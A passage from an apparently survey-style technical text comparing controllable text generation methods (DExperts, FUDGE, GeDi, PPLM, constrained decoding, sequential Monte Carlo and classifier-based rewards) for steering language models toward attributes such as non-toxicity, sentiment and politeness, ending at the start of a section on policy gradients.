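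The two methods differ most when the text already has the attribute. If a classifier scores two tokens 0.95 and 0.99, FUDGE favours the second by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or 1.04. The corresponding odds are 19 and 99, so DExperts favours it by a factor of 5.2 at α = 1 and 27 at α = 2. For scores of 0.01 and 0.05, the factors are nearly equal at α = 1: 5 for FUDGE and 5.2 for DExperts. Raising FUDGE's probability to a higher power doesn't reproduce this pattern. Matching the factor of 5.2 between 0.95 and 0.99 would take a power of about 40, which would also raise the factor of 5 between 0.01 and 0.05 to about 10^28.

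DExperts keeps steering text toward an attribute even when the text already has it. This is useful for toxicity, where most candidates are harmless and the remaining risk lies in small differences between high scores. It is more doubtful for politeness, because a classifier's score measures how certain it is that the text is polite. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 may only mean that the sentence repeats a polite word such as "kindly".

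The overshoot also means that, in general, no value of α gives P(X | a). With an exact classifier, FUDGE's factors cancel from one step to the next, but the odds do not. In the example, the candidates' odds average 1.39, while the prefix's odds are 0.64.

### Where the derivation fails

In practice, experts are fine-tuned on different text from the base model's, so they are not conditionals of the base model. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on online comments that Jigsaw had released for a competition, whereas GPT-2 had learned from web pages. If both experts model those comments well, their ratio still equals a change in odds, but only the odds among comments. A phrase that usually leads to abuse in a comment thread may be harmless in a news report. FUDGE has the same problem when its classifier learns from text that didn't come from the base model.

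The anti-expert was trained on comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and the expert on comments that none of them had called toxic. Neither was trained on comments that only a minority had called toxic, so both lack examples of contested cases, which are common with social attributes.

If the expert and anti-expert were exact conditionals of the base model, the base model's text would be a mixture of text with and without the attribute. Its probability for any token would then lie between the expert's and the anti-expert's, as it does in every row of the table above. Separately trained models may not satisfy this, because they have different training sets (about 1.4 million comments for the expert and 160,000 for the anti-expert) and make different errors.

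One of Liu and colleagues' results shows that the assumption is far from true. An exact non-toxic expert would write no toxic text, but when their actual expert wrote the continuations, 46.4 percent of prompts still produced at least one toxic continuation in 25, against 52.0 percent for GPT-2. Using the same expert together with the anti-expert to steer GPT-2 reduced this to 12.8 percent. Most of the useful information was therefore in the contrast between the two models. Both had learned the style of online comments, and subtracting one from the other removed much of what they shared. GeDi relies on the same cancellation, but it converts the two models' probabilities into a class probability, which cannot exceed 1, while DExperts uses their ratio directly, which has no upper limit.

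### The 2021 experiments

Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) with α = 2 on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection. They used the standard toxicity measure, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25, and computed perplexity with a larger GPT-2.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
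| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.094 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts) | 0.518 | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.094 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.248 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.186 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.334 |

If the risk were the same for every prompt, the fall from 0.520 to 0.128 would mean that the share of toxic continuations fell from 2.9 percent to 0.5 percent. Larger experts did not remove more toxicity than small ones, but they produced text with lower perplexity. The version with only an anti-expert removed a lot of toxicity but made the text less varied. The number of distinct three-word sequences, relative to the length of the text, fell from 0.85 to 0.73, while the full method kept it at 0.84.

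The comparisons with PPLM and GeDi are less clear than the table suggests. PPLM had almost no effect here, although Gehman and colleagues had measured a large effect and Krause and colleagues a moderate one. In Krause and colleagues' test, with 10 continuations per prompt on a larger GPT-2, the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.25 unsteered, 0.15 with PPLM and 0.04 with GeDi. Liu and colleagues had to retrain PPLM's classifier for a bigger model, and they chose its settings on twenty prompts because each run was so slow. Poor tuning may therefore explain part of the failure. GeDi ran with its recommended settings, which include a penalty on repeating words. That penalty probably accounts for some of its high perplexity.

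Human raters confirmed the direction of the result when they compared pairs of continuations from 120 prompts, with three raters for each pair. They rated DExperts as less toxic 10 percent more often than they did GPT-2, and found the two equally fluent. Most continuations are harmless whichever model writes them, so a modest gap is to be expected.

Like Krause and colleagues, Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada using the 100 tokens that OpenAI's interface returned. Experts based on GPT-2 lowered the toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111.

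The experts need little data. Liu and colleagues trained a pair on 40,960 tokens each, which is about 650 comments for the anti-expert. Training took around three minutes on one graphics processor, and the pair reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. More data helped further, but a community with its own definition of abuse could plausibly collect 650 examples.

For sentiment, they trained the experts on fewer than 5,000 film reviews each and set α to 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative. To make the task hard, they selected prompts from 100,000 sentence openings, choosing 2,500 that GPT-2 had continued negatively all 25 times and 2,500 that it had continued positively at least 24 times. Steering toward positive text made 36 percent of continuations positive on the negative prompts, compared with 27 percent for GeDi and 9 percent for PPLM. Steering toward negative text made 64 percent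 of continuations negative on the positive prompts. On neutral prompts, positive steering raised the share of positive continuations from 50 to 94 percent.

Using only an anti-expert barely worked on the negative prompts, where 4 percent of continuations were positive. Text that isn't negative can be neutral, so an anti-expert alone does little to make it positive. The same presumably holds for other social attributes, since text that isn't rude isn't necessarily warm.

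Strong steering can change a text's content as well as its sentiment. In a small rewriting trial, Liu and colleagues replaced the base model with one that reconstructs its input and steered it toward positive sentiment. One review praised a restaurant's food but complained of horrible, rude staff. The model rewrote it as "A very nice restaurant", which left out the complaint. Liu and colleagues presented the trial as a proof of concept and wrote that the approach needed more work.

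### Control strength and fluency

Pushing harder toward an attribute eventually damages the text, whatever the method. Liu and colleagues found a smooth trade-off for DExperts, in which raising α brings the output closer to the attribute but also raises its perplexity. They chose an α of 3.2 for sentiment because above that value each further gain in sentiment reduced fluency more. The best α depends on the use, and they contrast an aggressively positive marketing pitch with a chatbot that only has to be friendly.

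Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, measured this trade-off for PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts. They steered a medium-sized GPT-2 toward positive sentiment from two negative openings, "My dog died" and "The food is awful", varied each method's control strength and fitted a line to the results. For each ten-percentage-point rise in a classifier's positivity score, perplexity rose by 6.5 points with DExperts, 7.2 with FUDGE, 8.2 with GeDi and 13.7 with PPLM. The methods sampled from different numbers of tokens in that test, which affects perplexity. With 15 easier openings and top-10 sampling for every method, the same rise in positivity increased perplexity least with FUDGE, at 5.4 points, followed by DExperts at 6.8, GeDi at 9.4 and PPLM at 12.7.

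They blame the damage on steering at the wrong moments. When PPLM was steered toward military topics and given the opening "The potato", it wrote that the potato was "one of the world's first war weapons". The base model's likely next words at the point of the error were all about food, but the steering forced in a military one. To fix this, they multiply the control strength at each step by the total probability that the base model gives to a list of words related to the attribute, divided by a threshold. This weakens the steering when the base model is unlikely to use such words.

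For toxicity, the word list consists of toxic words, so the steering acts mainly when the base model is about to use one. On two prompts known to provoke insults, DExperts at its best setting lowered the average toxicity score from 75 to 29 percent but raised perplexity from 19.6 to 33.8. With the adjustment, the score was 31 percent and perplexity was only 20.8. Much of the loss in fluency therefore came from steering where there was little to avoid. Two prompts are weak evidence for a general claim, but the result is consistent with Shin and colleagues' finding that a fixed control strength leads to needless steering on words that grammar already determines.

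Perplexity does not capture every kind of damage. One of PPLM's continuations in the sentiment test began "My dog died when I gave him a wonderful surprise gift!" The sentence is grammatical and full of positive words, but it would be a bad reply from a chatbot. Human raters also scored the steered text much less favorably than the classifier did. DExperts at its best setting averaged 0.16 on a scale from −1 (conflicts with the target) to 1 (fully meets it), while the classifier gave the same texts an average positivity of 65 percent.

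### The four methods compared

The table summarizes what each method requires. Running times are multiples of the unsteered model's time in Liu and colleagues' toxicity test, except for FUDGE, which they did not run.

| Method | Access to the base model | Training data | Cost | Control strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Hidden states and gradients | Labelled texts, or a word list for a topic | About 270 times | Size and number of updates | Occasional gibberish, weak control |
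| GeDi | Output probabilities | Texts with and without the attribute | About 3 times | Power of 30 to 150 | High perplexity, uneven control over long texts |
| FUDGE | Logits of the likeliest tokens | Labelled texts, cut into prefixes | One run of a small classifier per candidate, usually 200 per token | Usually a power of 1 | Weak push, superficial changes |
| DExperts | Logits of the likeliest tokens | One set of texts for each expert | 2 to 3.6 times | α of about 2 to 3 | Steering past the point where the text has the attribute |

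Few studies compare more than two or three of these methods. Yang and Klein compared FUDGE with PPLM, Krause and colleagues compared GeDi with PPLM, and Liu and colleagues compared DExperts with both GeDi and PPLM. Gu and colleagues tested all four methods on sentiment, but only PPLM and DExperts on toxicity.

*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) compares FUDGE and DExperts directly, as baselines for its own method. On Liu and colleagues' toxicity test, FUDGE had a toxicity probability of 0.371 and DExperts 0.118. In a sentiment test with 15 neutral openings, a classifier trained on many kinds of text classified 79 percent of FUDGE's continuations as positive, compared with 95 percent for DExperts and 61 percent for unsteered GPT-2.

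There are reasons to be cautious about the gap in toxicity, even though it looks decisive. Kumar and colleagues give exactly the same figures for GPT-2, GeDi and DExperts as Liu and colleagues, so they apparently copied these and ran only FUDGE themselves. Perspective may have changed between the two evaluations. If it had started giving lower toxicity scores, as Pozzobon and colleagues later found, FUDGE would have looked better, so such a change can't explain FUDGE's poor result. FUDGE's text also had a perplexity of 13, about half that of unsteered GPT-2, and fewer distinct words, which Kumar and colleagues read as a sign of repetition. This may have come from narrower sampling, since Yang and Klein's couplet experiments drew from only ten tokens.

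The larger problem is that the comparison used each method's recommended settings, which are squared odds for DExperts and ordinarily the plain probability for FUDGE. DExperts therefore steered more strongly, and the gap in results doesn't show which method is better for the same loss of fluency. When Gu and colleagues varied the strength of both methods, the results were close. With top-10 sampling and the easier openings, the best setting for DExperts gave a positivity of 74 percent at a perplexity of 51, and the best for FUDGE gave 73 percent at 49. FUDGE came this close even though it was given the same classifier as PPLM, apparently without the training on prefixes that is FUDGE's main idea.

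Control strength therefore probably explains much of the difference in the toxicity test. FUDGE at a power of 1 would remove all toxicity if its classifier were exact, but an inexact classifier leaves some behind. DExperts overshoots, which gives it a margin against such errors. None of these studies tested politeness or warmth, so it is unknown whether that margin would help with either.

### Later versions and tests

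*Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) puts experts and classifiers into one framework. It defines the steered distribution as the one that minimizes a weighted sum of KL divergences from several models. For DExperts, the weights are 1 for the base model, α for the expert and −α for the anti-expert, so the result stays close to the base model and the expert and away from the anti-expert. This interpretation of α does not depend on Bayes' rule, and a classifier can be added to the same sum as an extra term.

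They also showed that the experts don't need separate training. A chat model with an instruction to be formal can serve as the expert, and the same model without the instruction as the anti-expert. Doubling the first model's logits and subtracting the second's produced a reply about pandas that opened with "Certainly, user" and gave the animal's Latin name. The reply was noticeably stiffer than the one produced with the instruction alone. Running several models is slow, so Dekoninck and colleagues adapted speculative sampling, in which a faster model drafts a few tokens and a slower one checks them together. This cut the number of model calls by up to 64 percent.

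Proxy tuning applies the DExperts formula to fine-tuning in general. The expert is a small model after fine-tuning, the anti-expert is the same model before fine-tuning, and the base is a much larger model with the same vocabulary. If fine-tuning doubled the small model's probability for a token, then with α = 1 the large model's probability for that token also doubles, before renormalization. The large model's parameters don't change. Because the anti-expert is the untuned small model rather than a model of bad text, the difference between the two small models contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including any side effects.

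Researchers were still using DExperts as a baseline in 2026, often on models as old as the method. In *Stop-Think-AutoRegress*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) extended GPT-2 Large to form a numerical plan for the whole continuation before writing the words. A small classifier steers the plan rather than the individual tokens. On 1,000 neutral prompts, this method reached lower toxicity than DExperts at the same perplexity and also did better on negative sentiment. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) groups DExperts with FUDGE, GeDi and PPLM as methods that reshape the next-token distribution. It proposes changing the numerical representation of the input instead, without needing access to logits.

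Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) replicated DExperts in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, steering the smallest GPT-2 with Liu and colleagues' original experts and α = 1.5. Perspective scored about 4.2 percent of the unsteered model's continuations of non-toxic prompts as toxic, and none of the steered model's. However, they drew only one continuation per prompt, which is a much easier test than scoring the worst of 25, and they added a repetition penalty to the steered model. Steering raised the time per continuation from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. Three equally small models should take about three times as long as one, so much of the slowdown probably came from the implementation.

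Surana and colleagues then switched to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that express prejudice against minorities without slurs or swearing, often in a polite tone. The share of continuations that Perspective scored as safe fell from 100 to 98.5 percent, which they call brittleness. The drop is small, and these continuations were 50 percent longer. But a high score is weak evidence of safety here, because polite wording makes such statements hard for a toxicity classifier to detect, just as it makes them hard for an anti-expert trained on overt abuse to suppress.

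## When can decoding guarantee an attribute?

PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts make an attribute more likely but don't guarantee it. Even FUDGE's couplets failed the check for metre, rhyme and sentence ending more than half the time. Some uses need a hard constraint, a condition that every output must meet. For example, a program that reads a language model's output as JSON, a standard format for structured data, can fail if one brace is missing.

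Decoding can reliably enforce a condition only if a program can check it. Fixed rules can determine whether a text contains a certain word, follows a grammar or has ten syllables. No such rules exist for politeness or contempt, so decoding toward those attributes has to rely on a classifier's score. A program can detect a banned word as soon as it appears, but it can't establish that a required word is missing until the text ends.

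### Masking forbidden tokens

Decoding programs usually enforce a rule by masking. Before each draw, the program sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity, so softmax gives those tokens zero probability and rescales the rest. If a banned word consists of several tokens, the program tracks how much of it has appeared and blocks the token that would complete it.

To enforce a grammar, the program uses a parser to track the text as the model generates it. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the rule as masking every token that provably leads to an output outside the grammar. For example, a JSON object or list has to begin with an opening brace or bracket, so the program masks everything else at the first step. This slows decoding only slightly. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues,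 2026) reports a slowdown of 8 percent, and *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports a method nearly as fast as unconstrained decoding.

Ordinary masking guarantees only that some valid ending exists, and the model may not reach it in time. For example, it can keep opening braces, each one legal, until it hits the length limit. Dang and colleagues tested this on function calls, in which a model requests information from another program, with a limit of 128 tokens. About 95 percent of the JSON outputs were valid, even when the program ran 16 drafts side by side. They then worked backward from the end to find which positions in the grammar can still reach a valid ending in the number of tokens left. With three tokens left and three unclosed braces, the model can only write a closing brace. With this change, all outputs were valid and generation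 slowed by 10 percent.

### Searching for required words

A mask can't make a model use a word, because almost any next token still allows the word to appear later. *NeuroLogic Decoding* (Lu, West and colleagues, 2020) handles required words with a form of beam search, which extends several drafts at once and keeps the best few after each token.

The developer writes the condition as a list of clauses, all of which must hold. A clause can offer alternatives, such as "catch or catches or caught", or ban a word. At each step the program discards drafts that can no longer satisfy a clause, such as those containing a banned word, and drafts that are too improbable or satisfy too few clauses. It then groups the remaining drafts by which clauses they satisfy and takes the best from each group in turn. Without this grouping, the beam would fill with drafts that used the easy words first and had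 no natural way to fit in the hard ones. A draft also gets a small bonus for starting a required phrase, such as "apple" for "apple tree".

Lu and colleagues tested NeuroLogic on everyday sentences that had to include about four given concepts. A fine-tuned GPT-2 included 82.2 percent of the concepts with ordinary beam search and 97.7 percent with NeuroLogic. Earlier search methods had also reached about 97 percent, but they reduced the overlap with human-written sentences relative to beam search, while NeuroLogic increased it. For recipes, NeuroLogic raised the share of listed ingredients that appeared from 86.5 to 95.8 percent and cut invented ingredients from 14.3 to 0.6 percent of the number listed.

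None of these figures is 100 percent. The program examines only a few of an enormous number of possible drafts, and if none satisfies every clause, it returns one that satisfies as many as possible. This method therefore makes a required word very likely to appear but does not guarantee it.

### Why masking distorts the output

Masking also changes the relative probabilities of the texts it allows. Suppose a model is completing "Your essay is" with two words, and the program bans "useless". The first word is "utterly" or "fairly", each with probability 0.5. After "utterly", the model writes "useless" with probability 0.9 and "charming" with probability 0.1. After "fairly", it writes "useless" with probability 0.1 and "charming" with probability 0.9.

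| Completion | Base model | Conditioned on the whole text | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| utterly useless | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| utterly charming | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| fairly useless | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| fairly charming | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The base model was nine times as likely to write "fairly charming" as "utterly charming", and a correctly steered model would keep that ratio. Masking makes the two equally likely. It removes nothing at the first step, because neither "utterly" nor "fairly" is banned. By the second step, half the drafts begin with "utterly", and masking allows only "charming" to follow it.

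The rule for P(X | a) would multiply the probability of "utterly" by 0.1 and that of "fairly" by 0.9, which are the chances that the finished text will avoid the banned word after each choice. Masking checks only whether an allowed text is still possible, so it multiplies both by 1.

The error can be very large. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes five random binary digits, where a string starting with 0 must be all zeros. This rule allows seventeen strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. With twenty digits, the all-zeros string should have a probability of 1 in 524,289, but masking would still give it 1/2.

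No efficient method can compute the correct probabilities for every model and every rule, unless some hard counting problems turn out to be easy. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove this even for the rule that a text must have an exact length. They construct a model that first writes a random string of zeros and ones, which assigns true or false to each variable in a logical formula. If the assignment makes the formula true, the text ends there, and otherwise it continues. For the formula "A or B", three of the four assignments make it true, so the text ends there with probability 3/4. Computing the probability of that length for a formula with many variables therefore amounts to counting the assignments that make it true. This model is a worst case built for the proof, which doesn't rule out good approximations on ordinary models. Some conditions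 are easy, such as a fixed opening, which the program puts in the prefix.

### Rejection, selection and weighted drafts

Rejection sampling avoids the distortion because it accepts or rejects only finished texts. In the essay example, it takes two attempts on average and returns "fairly charming" nine times as often as "utterly charming". It becomes impractical only when few texts pass.

Best-of-n selection generates a fixed number of drafts, n, and returns the one with the highest score, even if none has the desired attribute. If a tenth of the model's texts have the attribute, ten drafts will all lack it 35 percent of the time. When several drafts do pass, choosing the highest score changes the base model's proportions among passing texts. Both rejection and best-of-n also waste time finishing drafts that went wrong in the first few words.

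Sequential Monte Carlo uses that early information. It is an old statistical method that *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) applied to language models, partly to escape the dead ends into which masking leads. The program keeps several weighted drafts, known as particles. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeat three steps:

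1. Extend each draft by one token, using the mask.
2. Multiply the draft's weight by the share of probability that the mask left in place at this step.
3. Draw a new set of drafts from the old one in proportion to the weights, and then make the weights equal.

In the essay example, suppose that two of four drafts begin with "utterly" and two with "fairly". At the second word the mask leaves 0.1 of the probability after "utterly" and 0.9 after "fairly", so the weights become 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The "utterly" drafts hold 0.2 of a total of 2, or 10 percent, which is the correct share. In a longer text, the third step would then drop most of them and copy the others, so that the remaining effort went into drafts with better prospects. (In practice, Loula and colleagues redraw only when a few drafts hold most of the weight.)

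With few drafts, the result is only approximate. One time in sixteen, all four drafts will begin with "utterly", and no reweighting can then produce "fairly charming". The distribution becomes exact only as the number of drafts approaches infinity.

Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten drafts on formal languages, including database queries. Correcting the weights raised the accuracy of the queries from 55.9 percent with masking alone to 59.7 percent and the average quality score of generated molecules from 0.189 to 0.228, but made no significant difference to a planning task. They suggest that the distortion may be milder in such tasks than in ordinary prose. Adding checks too slow to run on every candidate token, such as simulating a plan to see whether it reached the stated goal, produced much larger gains. With these checks and redrawing, accuracy on the planning task rose from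 8.6 to 41.9 percent. A slow attribute classifier could replace such a check, but none of these tasks involved a social attribute. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the method to small models.

### Looking ahead

A better estimate of each token's chance of success reduces the number of drafts needed. Dang and colleagues get this estimate from a hidden Markov model, the same kind of simple language model that Weng and colleagues use in TRACE. They combine the model with the grammar and add up the probabilities of the valid endings. With eight drafts, the accuracy of database queries rose from 67.2 to 69.1 percent, but with a single draft it fell from 59.8 to 56.2 percent. In their timing test, decoding took 3 to 10 times as long as it did without constraints.

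Özgü and colleagues use a predictor that needs less compute and works like FUDGE. They sample 1,000 texts from the model, label each one valid or invalid with a parser, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the parser's current state and the next token. On a set of logic grammars, this brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the correct one, measured by KL divergence, at nearly the speed of masking. On database queries, a simple classifier that used both inputs beat plain masking in three cases out of four, but a version that used only the next token did much worse than masking in two of the four. The mask stays in place, so an error in the predictor can skew the output but can't make it invalid. *GrammarRL* (2026) also keeps the mask, but trains the language model itself with rewards for whole outputs.

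TRACE applies the same look-ahead to toxicity, where no mask can provide a guarantee. Weng and colleagues report that it lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.026, while perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 27.5. The 0.128 they list for DExperts isn't comparable, because it is Liu and colleagues' figure from 2021, before Perspective's scores dropped. Fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation, which they ran themselves, matched TRACE's 0.026 but produced less varied text. With TRACE, about one prompt in forty still led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25.

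### Turning a score into a constraint

A threshold turns a classifier's score into a condition that a program can check, such as "the probability of toxicity is below 0.01". Rejection sampling can enforce it directly. Kumar and colleagues instead search for a text that meets it, with a method called MuCoLa. They combine fluency and the thresholds in one number, the energy, which is low for good texts:

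E(y) = −ln P(y) + Σ_i λ_i · (f_i(y) − ε_i)

Here f_i(y) is a score that should be low, such as the probability of toxicity, ε_i is its threshold, and λ_i is a nonnegative weight. While a score is above its threshold, the program keeps raising the weight, so the penalty grows. Once the score is below the threshold, the weight shrinks toward zero and only −ln P(y) remains. The search then favours text that is likely under the base model, which is why the method uses a threshold instead of rewarding the lowest possible score.

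MuCoLa revises a whole text at once instead of writing from left to right. It starts with a fixed-length text of random tokens, each represented as a list of numbers. For up to 250 rounds, it shifts all the lists in the direction that lowers the energy, adds random noise and replaces each list with that of the nearest real token. The noise makes each run produce a different text. Because every round has a complete draft, the classifier can score the whole text instead of predicting the attribute from a prefix. However, MuCoLa takes 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary decoding.

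Kumar and colleagues set a threshold of 0.01 on their own classifier for the toxicity test that Liu and colleagues used for DExperts. Perspective still scored at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 8.8 percent of prompts, compared with 11.8 percent for DExperts. Some of these texts may have missed the threshold when the search ran out of rounds. Others probably met it, but Perspective still scored them as toxic because the two classifiers were trained on different labels.

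The sentiment results show more directly how much the outcome depends on the choice of classifier. When the constraint came from a classifier trained on film reviews, another film-review classifier rated 84.6 percent of the texts positive, but one trained on Yelp's business reviews rated only 77.5 percent positive. Requiring the text to satisfy both a film-review and a Yelp classifier raised the two figures to 93.7 and 91.0 percent, but made the texts somewhat less varied. A text that satisfies one classifier only because of that classifier's quirks is less likely to satisfy a second one trained on different data.

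Constraints can also conflict with each other. When Kumar and colleagues required both positive sentiment and a word typical of negative texts, or the reverse, the search failed about 90 percent of the time.

### Seventeen attributes at once

*C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for such conflicts. It covers 17 attributes: six emotions, five styles (including politeness and sarcasm), two tones and four topics. The user sets a target between 0 and 1 for each wanted attribute, such as 0.9 for joy.

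To write a first draft, the system runs a separate fine-tuned Llama 2 for each attribute and takes a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities. If two equally weighted models give a token 0.4 and 0.1, its value before rescaling is 0.2. Classifiers then score the draft, and the system computes an energy:

E(x) = Σ_i α_i · |C_i(x) − T_i| + Σ_j β_j · |C_j(x) − C_j(previous draft)|

C is a classifier's score, T is a target, and α and β are weights. The first sum measures how far the attributes are from their targets. The second handles conflicts by penalising changes to attributes that the current rewrite is supposed to leave alone. Another copy of Llama 2 turns the scores into rewriting instructions. It starts with the attribute furthest from its target, then adjusts the balance among the others and finally polishes the text.

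On short everyday stories, Li and colleagues report that C3TG reached an attribute accuracy of 90.4 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for its first draft alone and 78.5 percent without the penalty on side effects. Prompting a language model reached 89.5 percent. In a test with conflicting targets of 0.7 for fear and 1.0 for joy, C3TG missed its targets by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.19 for prompting and 0.27 for Dekoninck and colleagues' model arithmetic. The scores of the other attributes drifted by 0.16 with C3TG, 0.25 with prompting and 0.38 with model arithmetic.

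These figures probably overstate C3TG's accuracy, since accuracy is measured by classifier scores, apparently from the same classifiers that guided the rewriting. Human experts saw almost no difference between C3TG and prompting on the short stories, rating how well the attributes came through at 4.74 and 4.73 out of 5. On a second set of stories, they rated model arithmetic slightly higher than C3TG, at 3.77 against 3.65.

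The procedure doesn't guarantee its targets either. It is meant to stop when the energy falls to 0.025, but if that never happens, it returns the best draft so far. In the main worked example, the sentence "Life is a journey, and every day presents new opportunities to grow" ends up with a line about flexing "our courage muscles" and a final energy of 0.565. Li and colleagues mark all four targets as achieved, which is hard to reconcile with an energy well above the 0.025 threshold.

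Another problem with the targets is that a classifier's score measures certainty, not intensity. A joy score of 0.7 may belong to a mildly joyful text or to an ambiguous one, so a target of 0.7 doesn't specify which to write.

### Guarantees for social attributes

Word-level rules work for a social aim when that aim depends on the choice of particular words. German and French nouns for professions often have masculine and feminine forms, and translation systems tend to pick the stereotypical one. Lu and colleagues used NeuroLogic to require the form that matched the English pronoun and ban the other. The share of people translated with the correct gender rose from 60.5 to 91.0 percent in German and from 53.0 to 81.0 percent in French. The rules relied on another model that identified which person each pronoun referred to. When Lu and colleagues supplied the correct answers instead, the figures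 were 95.0 and 89.9 percent, so some of the errors came from rules that required the wrong word.

Politeness can't be reduced to word forms in this way. Suppose a developer requires "please" and "thank you" in feedback to students and bans every insult in the dictionary. The model can still write "Thank you for the essay. Please do not feel obliged to write another." The developer could also ban "do not feel obliged", but "do not feel obliged to reply" is kind in a letter of condolence. Banning a word also removes its harmless uses, including some by the groups the ban is meant to protect.

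TRACE shows how a score based on words can rise without the quality it is meant to measure. Weng and colleagues trained it to imitate 76 characters, giving each token a weight for each character. When asked to define freedom as Thor would, the steered model wrote about Loki, Odin and a "mighty Norse god". The reply uses the vocabulary of Thor's world but doesn't sound like Thor speaking. A classifier still scored TRACE above plain role instructions for the vast majority of the characters.

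A better classifier's scores would track the attribute more closely, but a threshold would still guarantee only the score. If 5 percent of a model's drafts are contemptuous, and a politeness classifier passes 20 percent of these and 98 percent of the rest, then about 1.1 percent of the texts that rejection sampling returns will be contemptuous. More attempts won't lower that share, because every returned text has already passed the classifier. A stricter threshold helps only if the classifier tends to score contemptuous texts lower than the others, which it may not do when the contempt is politely worded.

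The 1.1 percent figure also depends on the drafts being ordinary samples from the model. A method that searches for texts that pass the classifier may find more of its mistakes. In early trials of MuCoLa without the step that returns each position to a real token, most low-energy texts were garbled.

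## What happens when the classifier's score becomes a training reward?

The decoding methods leave the base model's weights unchanged and repeat their work for every text. Developers can instead use the classifier during training and change the weights until the model writes text with the attribute unaided. The classifier's score then serves as a reward, and training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes continuations for a batch of prompts.
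2. The classifier scores each finished text.
3. The program subtracts a KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's output distribution away from the base model's.
4. It adjusts the weights so that texts with a high net score become more probable and the others less so.

The score can also come from a reward model trained on people's choices between two replies. In the usual version, which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) describe in *Helping or Herding?*, the probability that people prefer reply 2 to reply 1 is σ(r₂ − r₁), where r is a reply's reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. An attribute classifier scores one text at a time, but the training loop is the same.

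### The distribution that training aims for

Write P for the base model, π for the model in training and r(X) for the reward of a text X. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(X)] − β · KL(π ‖ P), with X drawn from π

The number β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the base model. At β = 0, the best model would write only the text with the highest reward, so a chatbot rewarded for politeness would have a single polite reply. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this problem distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* and point out that even a perfect reward would cause it.

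For β above 0, the best distribution has a simple formula:

π*(X) = P(X) · exp(r(X)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that rewrites the objective as J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

If the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability, r(X) = ln P(a | X), and β = 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm and leaves P(X) · P(a | X) / Z. This is P(X | a), the distribution that rejection sampling and FUDGE are also designed to sample from. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat the base model as a prior and the reward as evidence. On this view, fine-tuning and decoding are two ways to sample from the same target distribution, and developers can choose the target separately from the method.

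Suppose a prompt has two possible answers.

| Answer | Base model | Classifier | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

At β = 1 the products are 0.24 and 0.18, so the second answer gets a probability of 0.18/0.42 = 0.43. The objective is highest for this tuned model, at −0.87, compared with −0.98 for the unchanged base model and −1.71 for a model that always gives the second answer. The control strength is 1/β, so at β = 0.25 the classifier's probabilities are raised to the fourth power and the second answer gets 0.95. That overshoots P(X | a), just as FUDGE does with a power of 4.

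The result also depends on the form of the reward. If the reward is the log-odds of the attribute, training at β = 1 multiplies the model's original probabilities by the odds, as DExperts does with exact experts, and the second answer gets 0.84. Many experiments instead use the classifier's probability as the reward, which gives the second answer only 0.31 at the same β. With that reward, in general no value of β produces P(X | a).

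The KL penalty can also make a prior hard to shift, because it preserves the base model's slant along with its fluency. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a base model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With the penalty's weight β set to 1, tuning raises the neutral reply only to 23 percent, because a reward difference of 1 multiplies its odds by 2.7, and those odds started at 9 to 1 against.

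### Policy gradients

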